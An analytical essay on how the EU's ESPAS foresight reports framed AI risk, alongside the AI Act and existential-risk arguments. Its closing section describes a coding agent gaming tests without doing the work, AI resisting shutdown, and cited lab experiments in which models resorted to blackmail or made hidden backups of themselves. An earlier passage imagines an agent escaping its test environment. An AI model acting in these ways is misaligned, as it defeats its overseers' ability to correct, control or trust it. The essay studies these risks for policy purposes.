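# How ESPAS has framed artificial intelligence and long-term technological risk

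## The 2019 report: jobs, and competition with the United States and China

The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS) is an informal network of nine EU institutions and bodies, including the European Commission and the European Parliament. Its members work together on foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to inform present decisions, as distinct from predicting one future. The network's main publications are its Global Trends reports, which came out in 2012, 2015, 2019 and 2024.

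Florence Gaub's *Global Trends to 2030* (2019) was the third of these reports and the first in four years. Gaub, then deputy director of the EU Institute for Security Studies, wrote it after a year of consultation with the other EU bodies in the network. A disclaimer at the end attributes the views to the authors alone. The report's content on AI is reasonable evidence of what senior officials thought worth publishing, but it does not commit their institutions to any position.

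### Why technology appears twice

Gaub sorts future developments into three groups by how fast they move and how much people can influence them. Mega-trends last a decade or more, and people can hardly reverse them before 2030. She counts seven, including climate change, demography and the changing distribution of power. Catalysts, such as trade, warfare and populism, unfold over six months to five years and speed up or slow down other trends. Game-changers are decisions that Europeans have yet to take, so she words them as questions.

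Gaub classes technology as a catalyst because it develops too fast to be a mega-trend, though its reach alone would qualify it as one. She even calls it a "meta-trend" because it affects nearly every other part of life. Technology also appears among the game-changers, under the question of how to manage new technologies, because she thinks Europe can shape these developments but cannot stop them.

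The double placement makes sense, but it leaves no obvious place for AI developments that would matter mainly after 2025. Gaub sets that year as the horizon for the catalysts, so the chapter on technology covers about six years, while the chapters on climate and population cover eleven. One chart goes slightly further, using a World Economic Forum survey of more than 800 technology executives and experts. Their average answers put the tipping point for AI in white-collar jobs at 2025 and for AI in decision-making at 2026.

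### Four counts of the jobs at risk

Gaub expects machines to gradually take over repetitive and mechanical work, and to create jobs as well as destroy them. Drivers, mail sorters and telephone operators are the most exposed. To show the size of the effect, she reprints a 2018 comparison by the European Political Strategy Centre, then the Commission's in-house think tank. It covers four lines of research. Three are by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford (2013); the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2018); and the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey (2017). The fourth consists of two studies of industrial robots, one by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on the United States (2017) and one by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, on Europe (2018).

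| Research | What it counts | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations, 702 of them | United States | 47% of employment at risk |
| OECD | Jobs, judged by the tasks in each | OECD countries | 14% of jobs highly automatable, about 66 million |
| McKinsey | Over 2,000 activities within 800 occupations | 46 countries | Under 5% of occupations fully automatable, but up to 30% of hours worked by 2030 |
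| Acemoglu and Restrepo; Bruegel | Employment where firms use robots | United States; six EU countries | In Europe, one more robot per thousand workers cuts the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points |

The distance between 47% and 5% looks like a quarrel about how good machines will get. Much of it comes from what each team chose to count. Take an invented occupation of 1,000 accounts clerks. Of these, 200 do nothing but enter data, which software could do, and the other 800 spend half the day on data entry and half on the telephone with customers, which it could not. Frey and Osborne's method gives the occupation a single probability. If that probability is high, all 1,000 clerks count as at risk. The OECD's method looks behind the job title at what each clerk does, and might count only the 200. McKinsey's method adds up the hours and finds that 60% of them could go, yet the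 occupation stays off its list of fully automatable ones, because customers still ring. All three can be right about the same office. (The studies also cover different countries and different years, so the figures would not match exactly even if the methods did.)

All three estimate what machines could technically do, not future unemployment. How much of that work machines actually take over depends on wages, the price of equipment, law and habit. The comparison blurs this distinction when it equates the OECD's 14%, an estimate of jobs that machines could do, with around 66 million job losses.

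The robot research measures what happened to employment in places where firms had installed the machines, so it is firmer evidence than a judgement about technical potential. In Europe, one more robot per thousand workers went with a fall of 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points in the employment rate, which is the share of a population, usually adults of working age, who are in work. That is 160 to 200 fewer people in work for every 100,000 in that population. If 70,000 of the 100,000 had jobs to begin with, the increase would be 70 robots, and each robot would go with the loss of between two and three jobs. Young people, men and workers with a middle level of education bear most of the loss. The research concerns industrial robots, and there is no good reason to assume that software for office work would have the same effect.

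Gaub concludes cautiously that nobody knows how many jobs technology threatens or will create, which is about what the comparison supports. Her optimism about new jobs has less support. She cites a *Huffington Post* article on a figure from Dell, the computer maker, for the statement that most jobs of the future do not exist yet. She proposes training and lifelong learning as the remedy, and Noonan (2019), announcing the report for the European Parliament's research service, gave education similar prominence. Gaub also writes that populist parties could thrive on large-scale unemployment if it did set in.

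### Behind China and the United States

Gaub's 2019 report covers automation in one chapter and a table, while rivalry between powers comes up in nearly every part. In the foreword, Ann Mettler, who chaired ESPAS, asks how the EU can avoid ending up as a middle power caught between the United States and China. She states as fact that Europeans lag behind both in emerging technologies, from AI to quantum computing. Gaub repeats the claim in the chapters on geopolitics and technology and again among the game-changers. She expects a state's influence to depend less on population and military spending than on its ties to others, including the technology it can pass on to them. She also expects states that lead in new technologies to have more of that influence.

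The evidence for the lag is thin. Gaub mentions research and patents but gives no figures for AI, such as patents, researchers or investment. Her closest figures are for total spending on research and development, which was 2.03% of GDP in the EU, 2.79% in the United States, 3.29% in Japan and 2.07% in China. On this measure the EU was clearly behind the United States but almost level with China. Europe may well have trailed China in AI in 2019, but these figures don't establish that. The report is also inconsistent, because its closing pages say Europe "falls behind China" in innovation as a consequence of doing nothing, while the foreword says it was already behind.

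Europe's other role is to set ethical standards. Mettler calls the Union a "normative superpower", and Gaub wants it both to innovate strongly and to write rules against the use of machines for warfare, totalitarian control and disinformation. Gaub treats these rules as part of the competition. She describes a distinctly European system of digital regulation as a contribution to "the ongoing race for digital leadership", and warns that others will write the rules if Europe does not. In the same passage she asks whether Europeans are willing to invest, deregulate, anticipate and legislate, but does not explain how deregulating and legislating would fit together.

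Each of the abuses Gaub lists is committed by a person, whether a commander, a dictator or a propagandist. She discusses the ethics of what people do with machines, but does not ask here whether the machines would do what people want. The 2019 report applies the term "strategic autonomy", the EU's ability to act without depending on other powers, to defence and not to AI. Gaub calls it "no longer a mere option" because American attention is moving to Asia and Europe will have to provide for its own security.

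The 2019 report covers the labour market, competition between powers and the question of rules, and the competition gives the other two much of their urgency. This makes it hard to argue that ESPAS took up these subjects one after another, and the dates of its earlier work make it harder. ESPAS issued a study of geopolitics and international power to 2035 in September 2017. At its conference that November, Gaub sat on a panel about strategic rivalry and war which considered killing by algorithm, far from any decision-maker, and the closing speakers named AI as a challenge of the near future, according to Schmertzing, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Global Trends to 2030*. The study of economic and social trends by Gros, Alcidi and colleagues (2018), in *Global Trends to 2035*, appeared in November 2018, at least a year after ESPAS began discussing AI as a matter of war and power.

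### Superintelligence in one clause

The 2019 report ends with two scenarios for 2030. Gaub presents them as extremes and expects the real future to fall somewhere between. In the first, Europe acts, and AI takes over repetitive jobs while people keep the main ones and steer the technology for their own well-being. An international agreement on autonomous weapons keeps humans in charge of lethal decisions. In the second, nobody regulates, and robots kill indiscriminately in war, jobs disappear without replacement, "the unchecked evolution of superintelligence replaces human intelligence", and the abuse of big data undermines democracy and even free will.

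This is a remarkable statement for a document that EU institutions published jointly in 2019 and that looks ahead to 2030. Superintelligence, meaning AI more able than the most capable humans, appears nowhere else in the text, and Gaub does not explain how it would come about. It is also unclear what "replaces" means. It could mean that machines do the thinking people are now paid to do, or that they make the decisions, or something worse. The word "unchecked" implies that somebody could check it, but she does not say who or how.

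The technology chapter is no more help. Gaub writes in large type that machine intelligence is beginning to rival human intelligence. Further down the page she grants that robots will replace jobs and adds that this "does not mean we are heading towards a world where robots dominate humans". Both statements could be true, since machines could rival human intelligence without dominating humans, but the second needs an argument and Gaub gives none. In the pages on managing new technologies, to which the chapter refers the reader, she notes that for some, AI seems to pose a mainly philosophical question about what it means to be human. She then moves on to economics and geopolitics. She had at least one source for a fuller discussion in Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book much concerned with superintelligence, but her endnotes cite it for the list of jobs that machines will take.

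She may have meant that robots will not dominate humans provided that somebody acts in time, which would reconcile the denial with the scenario. But she left out that condition, which would be the important part.

The report does mention human extinction, but in its chapter on climate. Gaub writes that if temperatures rise more than 1.5 degrees and keep climbing after 2030, the result will be more droughts and floods, poverty for hundreds of millions, the likely demise of the most vulnerable populations and, at worst, the end of humankind. She is calmer about other old fears, usually because of the historical record. The great famine that people predicted in the 1970s never came, and by her account no pandemic has killed more than 6% of the world's population. This reasoning has some force for risks with a long historical record, but there is no such record for machines that rival human intelligence.

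### The Cassandra argument

The introduction to the 2019 report comes closest to setting out a principle for handling frightening forecasts. Gaub observes that studies of the future are nearly always pessimistic. People lean towards the negative, and negative statements get more attention. Citing an earlier study of her own, she adds that pessimism does not make forecasts more accurate. She argues that it also does harm, because the more catastrophic the news, the less likely people are to act on it. She calls this the "Cassandra Curse" and gives two explanations. The change required is so large that it paralyses people, and an abstract forecast does not show them what it would mean for their own lives. Since the purpose of foresight is to prompt action, she concludes that it should not terrify, and she promises to write in a spirit of "constructive optimism".

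Her evidence is too weak to justify her confidence. She cites the failure of pictures of dying cancer patients to stop people from smoking. To show a curse, she would need evidence that smokers who saw the pictures quit less often than those who did not, and she offers no such comparison. The name also fits badly, because in the Greek story Cassandra's prophecies were true and the Trojans' mistake was not believing them.

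Even if the psychology is right, it only supports presenting the danger concretely and in proportion, along with something the reader can do about it. It doesn't justify leaving out an unlikely disaster. That would require showing that officials can't act even after reading a sober paragraph that includes a probability and a remedy, and preparing for unpleasant possibilities is part of their job. Gaub's own method also supports including such disasters. She defines foresight as the study of several possible futures, and her diagram of a widening cone includes merely possible futures alongside probable ones. She also holds that foresight succeeds when it leads to action. By that standard, a remote catastrophe belongs in the report whenever cheap steps today would make it less likely.

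In fairness, Gaub never uses the argument to excuse silence about AI. She may have passed over the subject because the horizon was short, or because loss of human control struck her as far-fetched; the text does not settle it. (Whether it is far-fetched is a matter of dispute among writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.)

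Gaub does not follow this rule, if it ever was one, in her climate chapter. She names the worst outcome and sets out who produces the emissions, what Europe has already promised and which governments have to act. The game-changer on climate adds what Europe might do next. She concedes that a decade of warnings had failed to produce the necessary response, which supports the idea of the curse. But she expects unpopular measures to become easier as people begin to feel the effects of warming, and she does not soften the message in the meantime.

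The Centre for Future Generations' *Future-Proofing Europe* credits the 2019 report with highlighting climate challenges before the new Commission made the Green Deal, the EU's programme for a climate-neutral economy, the centre of its agenda. The credit should be small, since the Commission had published a long-term climate strategy in November 2018, months before the report came out. Still, the report's mention of extinction does not seem to have stopped policymakers in Brussels from acting on climate change.

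## The 2024 report and the debate over the EU AI Act

The fourth Global Trends report, *Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024), appeared on 15 April 2024, a month after the European Parliament voted for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It addresses the leaders who would take office after that June's European elections, describing ten trends and posing strategic questions without recommending answers. A disclaimer again states that the report does not bind the nine institutions.

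### Where AI appears

AI appears in seven of the ten trend chapters, counting a mention of machine learning in medicine, but rarely for more than a sentence or two at a time. In the geopolitics chapter, Noonan and colleagues expect it to change how states conduct diplomacy and war. They expect far-reaching consequences for education in the economics chapter and worry about misuse in the democracy chapter. They go furthest in the technology chapter, where they write that AI could raise productivity, help the green transition and, towards 2040, become "a peer in human collaboration". They also see it as a possible geopolitical tool, and describe the major powers as seeking strategic autonomy, a term the 2019 report used only for defence, in critical technologies.

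Someone who read only the report's foreword, executive summary and conclusion would not learn that ESPAS considered AI important, because none of them mentions it. *Choosing Europe's future* (Noonan, 2024), a summary that one of the drafters wrote for Parliament's research service that May, does not mention AI either. It highlights Europe's rapid warming, the shrinking workforce and the gap in women's health.

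### Exposed jobs, and a score of 0.4

According to Noonan and colleagues, about 40% of workers worldwide and 60% in advanced economies are in jobs highly exposed to AI. The figures come from a January 2024 study by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A job is exposed if AI could do, or help with, much of the work in it, so the figures include people whom AI would make more productive as well as people it would replace. Judges and telemarketers are both exposed, for example, but telemarketers are at greater risk of being replaced. The IMF estimated that roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies could benefit from AI, while workers in the other half might face lower pay or lose their jobs. ESPAS gives its readers only the total exposure, although a government deciding whom to retrain would need this breakdown.

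The next page carries a 2019 Commission chart that projects employment by occupation to 2030 and, according to its caption, assumes "no significant disruption by new technologies". That is a strong assumption if 60% of jobs are highly exposed to AI.

The 2019 report said that Europe lagged in AI but gave no figures. A 2021 analysis by the McKinsey Global Institute has since provided one. It compares Europe with the leading region in ten technologies, on a scale where 1.0 means the two are level and 0.5 means Europe has half as much. Europe scores 0.4 in applied AI, which covers language processing, computer vision, speech technology and automated decisions.

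The score averages three ratios, for innovation, production and adoption, so regions with different weaknesses can get the same score. A region that scored 0.9 on research, 0.1 on the size of its companies and 0.2 on adoption would average 0.4, the same as a region that scored 0.4 on all three. The first would need capital and customers, while the second would need help in all three areas. The analysis also predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover Europe's position in generative AI, a technology ESPAS raises concerns about elsewhere in the same chapter.

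Other figures in the chapter suggest that the gap is mainly with the United States. Europe has 14% of worldwide funding for "deep tech" (advanced technology aimed at hard social problems), compared with over 60% for the United States and 12% for China. These figures cover technology in general, but they give little support to the 2019 complaint that Europe trailed both rivals.

### "The biggest disruptor"

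In the technology chapter, Noonan and colleagues write that the spread of generative AI "could be the biggest disruptor since the EU was founded" because of its potential impact on skills and education, the economy and the welfare state. An endnote cites *The Digital World towards 2040*, a 2023 report by the European Internet Forum (EIF), which members of the European Parliament lead and technology companies help to run.

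EIF's *The rise of AI & Intelligent Autonomy*, the executive summary of that report, makes the bolder claim that AI in general could be the biggest disruptor for Europe since the Second World War, because it could change the social contract, under which citizens accept a government's authority in return for protection and order. The summary presents generative AI as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be able to learn and apply knowledge across many tasks as a person does. It also describes the AI Act as "just the beginning of the long road ahead".

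ESPAS kept the superlative but dropped the references to the social contract, AGI and the AI Act. It also made the comparison vaguer, because the European Union in its present form dates from 1993 and the first of its predecessor communities from the early 1950s, and the choice of date changes which developments AI is compared with. Neither text explains how to compare AI with developments such as the internet or the fall of the Berlin Wall.

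The most damaging omission is AI's effect on the social contract, because Noonan and colleagues devote a whole section of their strategic choices to rewriting that contract. The section covers housing, wages, pensions, ageing and migration but never mentions AI. If generative AI could upend the welfare state, the section should have addressed how Europe would then pay for pensions and public services.

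The endnote is also weaker support than it looks. The EIF report is itself a piece of foresight, so ESPAS is citing another group's judgement rather than a measurement. The two groups also have close ties. EIF's *The driving forces behind our Forum* lists James Elles, a co-founder of the Forum, as honorary president of ESPAS, and the Forum's board includes lobbyists from Microsoft, Cisco and Qualcomm. According to EIF's *The Digital World towards 2040 report*, the Forum arranged for Ajit Jaokar of Oxford, who wrote the report, to present an interim version to an audience that included ESPAS representatives. None of this is improper, but it means the EIF report is not a fully independent source for the claim.

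### "Taking over"

The other striking sentence is a page earlier: "An extreme risk is of AI 'taking over' and provoking real life catastrophes." The next sentence deals separately with misuse by malign actors, so the drafters evidently meant something that AI might do without anybody wanting it. In 2019 ESPAS had denied that the world was heading for domination by robots, so listing a takeover among the risks in 2024 was a real change of position, even if the drafters put "taking over" in quotation marks.

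The 2024 report does not say what AI would take over or by what steps, how likely this is, or what anyone could do about it. The only endnote in the paragraph supports a figure for the digital sector's electricity use. The sentence about AI taking over appears under the heading "What we observe today", which can't be the right place for it, and the pages on uncertainties towards 2040 do not return to the subject. The strategic choices refer only to "potential harms".

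The drafters give more room to another remote danger, an unconstitutional change of government in a member state, which weakens the defence that they had ten subjects to cover and, as they state, did not aim at a complete analysis. In the chapter on democracy, they concede that such a change may be only a remote possibility, but argue that recent history shows the wisdom of addressing even the most unwanted outcomes. They also conclude from the pandemic that early warning costs almost nothing compared with the disaster. Both arguments apply at least as well to an AI takeover, unless the drafters thought it too improbable to discuss, in which case they might have left it out.

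The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, quotes both sentences and credits ESPAS with recognising "unprecedented systemic risks" from misuse and from AI itself, which is more than the sentences contain. It also complains that ESPAS underestimates AI. It argues that a machine "peer" might arrive well before 2040, and that generative AI is only one part of a wider class of general-purpose systems that were already showing early signs of persuasion, long-term planning and autonomous decision-making. The complaint about dates has held up, since by late 2026 AI agents were doing long stretches of programming and research with little help. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, which the Centre later co-wrote with RAND Europe, put the plausible arrival of AGI between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, and called on the Commission's president to order a report on how to prepare.

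### How the law came to cover general-purpose models

While ESPAS was preparing its report, EU lawmakers were debating the same technology in much more detail. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the final text, still reflects that origin, since it also amends EU rules on tractors, motorcycles, aircraft, ships' equipment and railways. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, with strict rules for a program that chooses among job applicants and almost none for a spam filter.

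ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme. The model behind it could screen job applicants, write spam or help a chemistry student, and its developer could not know how each user would use it. Parliament responded in June 2023 by adding duties for the developers of such models.

By then the debate extended beyond products. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read the sentence to Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). It said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside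 pandemics and nuclear war. She then called for guardrails, a global scientific panel like the one on climate, and responsible innovation, and offered the AI Act as the guardrails.

The Commission president did not explain how the AI Act, which began with product safety, would make extinction less likely. But she had raised the danger in Parliament seven months before the 2024 report came out, and the Commission is a member of ESPAS. A taboo on the subject in Brussels therefore does not explain why ESPAS gave it only a single unsourced sentence.

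When she spoke, Parliament and the member states were still negotiating, and the next round was due on 2 October, Mangin reported in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*. The talks nearly broke down over general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. They argued that the danger lies in how people use a model, and that early rules would burden Europe's few developers, such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Parliament's negotiators replied that a small firm building on another company's model cannot inspect or repair it, so regulating only users would place the duties on those least able to meet them.

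Parliament had the stronger argument about flaws in the model itself, because a hospital that buys a chatbot can restrict what staff do with it but can't retrain it. The three governments had a fair point about small developers, though, and the December 2023 compromise addressed it by reserving the heaviest duties for the most capable models. Parliament approved the resulting law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

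### What the Act requires

One part of the final AI Act classifies AI systems by use, as the 2021 proposal did, and the other regulates the general-purpose models those systems are built on.

| What the Act covers | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; harmful manipulation | Nobody may sell or use them |
| High-risk systems | Software that ranks job applicants or marks exams | Risk management, documentation, human oversight |
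| Systems that could mislead | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that AI is involved |
| Other systems | Spam filters, most video games | Almost none |
| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable of these models | Testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity |

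Under the AI Act, systemic risk means large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Nobody can measure this risk directly, so the law uses training computation as a proxy. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, while a model with 70 billion parameters and the same data needs 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

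Computation is a crude measure of capability, and the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes it as only one of the relevant approximations. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Cheaper hardware pushes more models over it, including mediocre ones, which is a reason to raise it, but better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. If methods improved threefold each year, a model as capable as one at the threshold would need only about a ninth of the computation two years later, and would escape the presumption. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold for such changes, and the Commission can also place a model in the top group on other evidence.

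The AI Act is much more specific than ESPAS about losing control of AI. Recital 110, in its preamble, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It links systemic risk to a model's autonomy and access to tools, and also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Parliament had already approved this wording when ESPAS published its sentence about AI "taking over".

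The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns the recital into specific procedures. Independent experts drafted it, and developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible sources. Signatories with models in the top group must always assess this risk, set in advance the level they would accept, test the model and report to the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. ESPAS had not named a remedy, and the Code provides one, but its strength is uncertain because developers still decide much of what counts as acceptable.

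### ESPAS's question and the law's answer

*Global Trends to 2040* never uses the term "AI Act", even in its endnotes. Noonan and colleagues praise two other laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, as proof that Europe can act quickly in fast-changing fields. In the same paragraph they describe American rules on AI as a "light touch approach, attractive for investors", but they do not explain how Europe was about to regulate AI.

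Timing is the most likely explanation, because the member states did not give the Act their final approval until May 2024. But the report welcomes the Commission's 2023 package on defending democracy, whose main law was still a proposal. Another possible reason is a wish to stay out of a dispute between the institutions that were jointly publishing the report, although Parliament's vote had largely settled it.

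Omitting the Act weakens the strategic question that ends the report's pages on technology, which is how EU rules can encourage innovation and bring economic benefits while guarding against harm. The report also asks earlier what should be regulated, how, and by whom. The Act had just set out answers to these questions. It regulates risky uses and the most capable models, with duties that grow with the risk, and it puts national authorities in charge of most systems and the Commission in charge of general-purpose models. It also makes some concessions to innovation, including supervised test schemes for new products. The debate worth having in April 2024 was whether these answers were good, but the report does not tell readers that they existed.

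ESPAS does take one side, perhaps without meaning to, by writing that the EU must "strike a balance" between promoting technology and protecting society. The Centre for Future Generations rejects this implied trade-off between safety and innovation. It argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and that Europe lags because it lacks scale and ambition. Its examples are Germany's renewable energy law of 2000, which created early demand for solar panels, and NASA, which by the Centre's account was buying every integrated circuit in the world in 1962. These examples show that governments can help an industry by ensuring demand for its products, but they don't test the effects of safety rules. The Centre's closest parallel to the AI Act is European regulation of genetically modified food, and it admits that those rules slowed down safe products. The Centre may be right that the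 AI Act need not reduce European innovation much, but its examples don't show this.

### Delay and enforcement, 2024 to 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was to apply in stages, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The prohibitions applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the rest was due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, some until as late as August 2028, because the technical standards were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026. It deferred the high-risk dates but also added two prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide.

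The AI Act's rules on uses such as hiring and education, which date from 2021, are not yet in force, but its rules on general-purpose models, which three governments tried to keep voluntary, are. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

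These powers may not cover what happens inside a laboratory. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If an AI agent built on a model not yet on sale escaped its test environment and got into other companies' computers, the developer could argue that the Act did not apply. That argument looks weak for a model already on sale.

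The Commission could reply that, under Recital 110, systemic risks can arise at any stage of a model's lifecycle, but recitals are not binding on their own and only guide how courts interpret the articles. If courts accepted the developer's argument, the Act's duties on loss of control would begin only when a model goes on sale, even though an agent can escape from a laboratory before then.

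## ESPAS on losing control of AI, compared with existential-risk arguments

ESPAS's *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040* warns about AI much more plainly than the Global Trends reports of 2019 and 2024. The risks listed in its summary include "the existential one for humanity, of losing control over technology" once AI outperforms the brightest people. In 2019 ESPAS wrote of the end of humankind only in connection with climate change, and in 2024 it mentioned AI "taking over" in one sentence, without explaining it.

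The ESPAS website lists the paper without a date, but its last page gives the date as November 2025. The network's steering group commissioned it, and six authors wrote it with help from officials of the Commission, the Parliament and the Court of Auditors. They read the literature, held a workshop, interviewed senior experts and queried AI models run by the Commission's research centre. They do not report what they asked the models or where they used the answers. The paper carries the usual disclaimer, so its warning does not bind the institutions.

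The paper opens by slightly misstating the best-known claim of the 2024 report, which called the spread of generative AI potentially the biggest disruptor since the EU was founded. ESPAS now writes that it "found" AI could be the biggest technological disruptor for Europe since the Second World War. The wider subject and earlier date bring the claim closer to the European Internet Forum's original wording. The word "technological" is new and makes the claim easier to defend, since AI no longer has to be more disruptive than political events such as the fall of the Berlin Wall. "Found" is too strong for a judgement that ESPAS borrowed. Citing the Forum's report, the paper also says that AI could change Europe's social contract, a point the 2024 report left out.

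### AGI in two years, or in ten

ESPAS defines AGI as AI able to perform any complex intellectual task that a human can, including reflection and independent learning. Superintelligence, which would exceed the most brilliant minds, might follow, depending on scientific advances and policymakers' choices. ESPAS reports that some experts expect AGI within two or three years and others in a decade or later. It cites a July 2025 paper by Vladimír Šucha of the European University Institute, whom it also consulted, for the shorter estimate, but gives no source for the longer one.

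A joint study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), published a month later, defines AGI less strictly, as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. A system that could do nine-tenths of office work but no original mathematics might meet this definition but not the one ESPAS uses. The study's estimate of 2030 to 2040, or earlier, is based on this looser definition. It also quotes von der Leyen telling a 2025 budget conference that the Commission now expected AI to approach human reasoning "already next year", having once assumed 2050.

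If the short estimate were right, AGI would exist for about twelve of the fifteen years that ESPAS set out to study, yet the paper contains no scenario in which it arrives. The authors project the value of the quantum market in 2040 and divide it among computing, communication and sensing, without considering how AGI would affect those figures. They could have used the CFG report cited in their first endnote as a model. It has five scenarios for AI, including one in which AI systems automate their own improvement, but the authors cite it mainly to support a point about the concentration of power.

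### From capable machines to an irreversible loss

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument that AI could permanently end human control widely known, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later broke it into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022).

The argument starts with the possibility that developers will learn to build systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans and act on them. Developers have good commercial reasons to do so, because a system that finishes a job is worth more than one that only gives advice.

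The aims of such a system may also differ from what its developers intended, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well and does not write a goal into the model. If developers reward a programming agent whenever its code passes a set of tests, an agent that learned to write good software would earn the same score as one that learned to satisfy tests. The developers would discover the difference only when the second agent found a way to pass without doing the work. RAND Europe describes two unsolved problems: stating what people want, and training a model to pursue it reliably in unfamiliar situations.

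A system with the wrong aims would also have a reason to resist correction. Bostrom argues that almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on, keeps its present goal and gains resources. It could resist shutdown without malice or fear of death, because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal. There is some experimental support for this. RAND Europe cites work by Anthropic in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail when their goals were threatened, and work by Apollo Research in which models made hidden backups of themselves. Researchers staged these situations to see whether the behaviour could occur, so the results don't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

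Finally, the loss of control could be permanent. People usually recover from bad technology because they can still repair, ban or replace it. A system that could out-plan them and copy itself elsewhere might take away that ability, leaving them unable to correct even the first serious mistake.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step happening by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. The table shows his figures beside what ESPAS wrote.

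| Step | Carlsmith | ESPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning AI becomes feasible | 65% | Accepts it, with dates from two years to over a decade |
| Developers have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Accepts it, naming efficiency, competitiveness and profit |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than flawed but attractive ones | 40% | Lists "alignment" once, as a research topic |
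| Some flawed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | Omits it |
| The damage grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Warns of "irreversible results" without describing how |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Accepts it |

His figures multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Neither number is a measurement, since each step is one philosopher's judgement. Raising his figure for the difficulty of making AI safe from 40% to 80%, for example, would double the result. But the list lets readers find the step they reject. ESPAS gives no probability, not even "low" or "high", and it accepts the beginning and end of the argument but skips most of the middle.

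### The missing cause

ESPAS argues that people may struggle to keep control of AI once it becomes highly autonomous and needs little or no human input. This doesn't follow from autonomy alone, because an autopilot flies for hours without input and the pilot can still switch it off. The danger comes from a system that has aims of its own and some means of protecting them, and the paper mentions neither.

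The authors worry at more length about the values of foreign companies and governments. They fear, for example, that dominant models will reflect American ideas about free speech. A model could do exactly what its Californian developer wants and still break European hate speech law. That is a disagreement between people, which Europe could settle by building its own model. Owning the model would not solve the separate problem of a model that did not do what Europeans intended.

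ESPAS relies on authorities for its account of the danger. It cites a May 2023 article about Geoffrey Hinton, later a Nobel laureate, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and some thirty governments backed. It then says that "these concerns" led to the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The order is odd, because the article and the Safety Report both came out after the letter, and Hinton did not sign it. ESPAS does not say whether it thinks a pause was a good idea, or mention that the laboratories carried on training.

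The Safety Report is also more cautious than the paper suggests. According to the 2025 edition, some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. ESPAS repeats the warning but leaves out the disagreement, which officials would need to know about to decide how much to spend on the problem.

The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, published two months before the ESPAS paper and partly based on consultations through ESPAS, covers the causes better. It calls for assessing the risks of "misuse, malfunction or misalignment" in the most advanced models and for the EU to influence what goals technological systems optimise for. It also recommends a precautionary approach to superintelligence, which it groups with human augmentation, ocean exploration and reflecting sunlight to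 cool the planet. But it never says that misaligned AI could threaten humanity's survival. An official would have to read both documents to learn that misalignment is the suspected cause and that permanent loss of control is the feared result.

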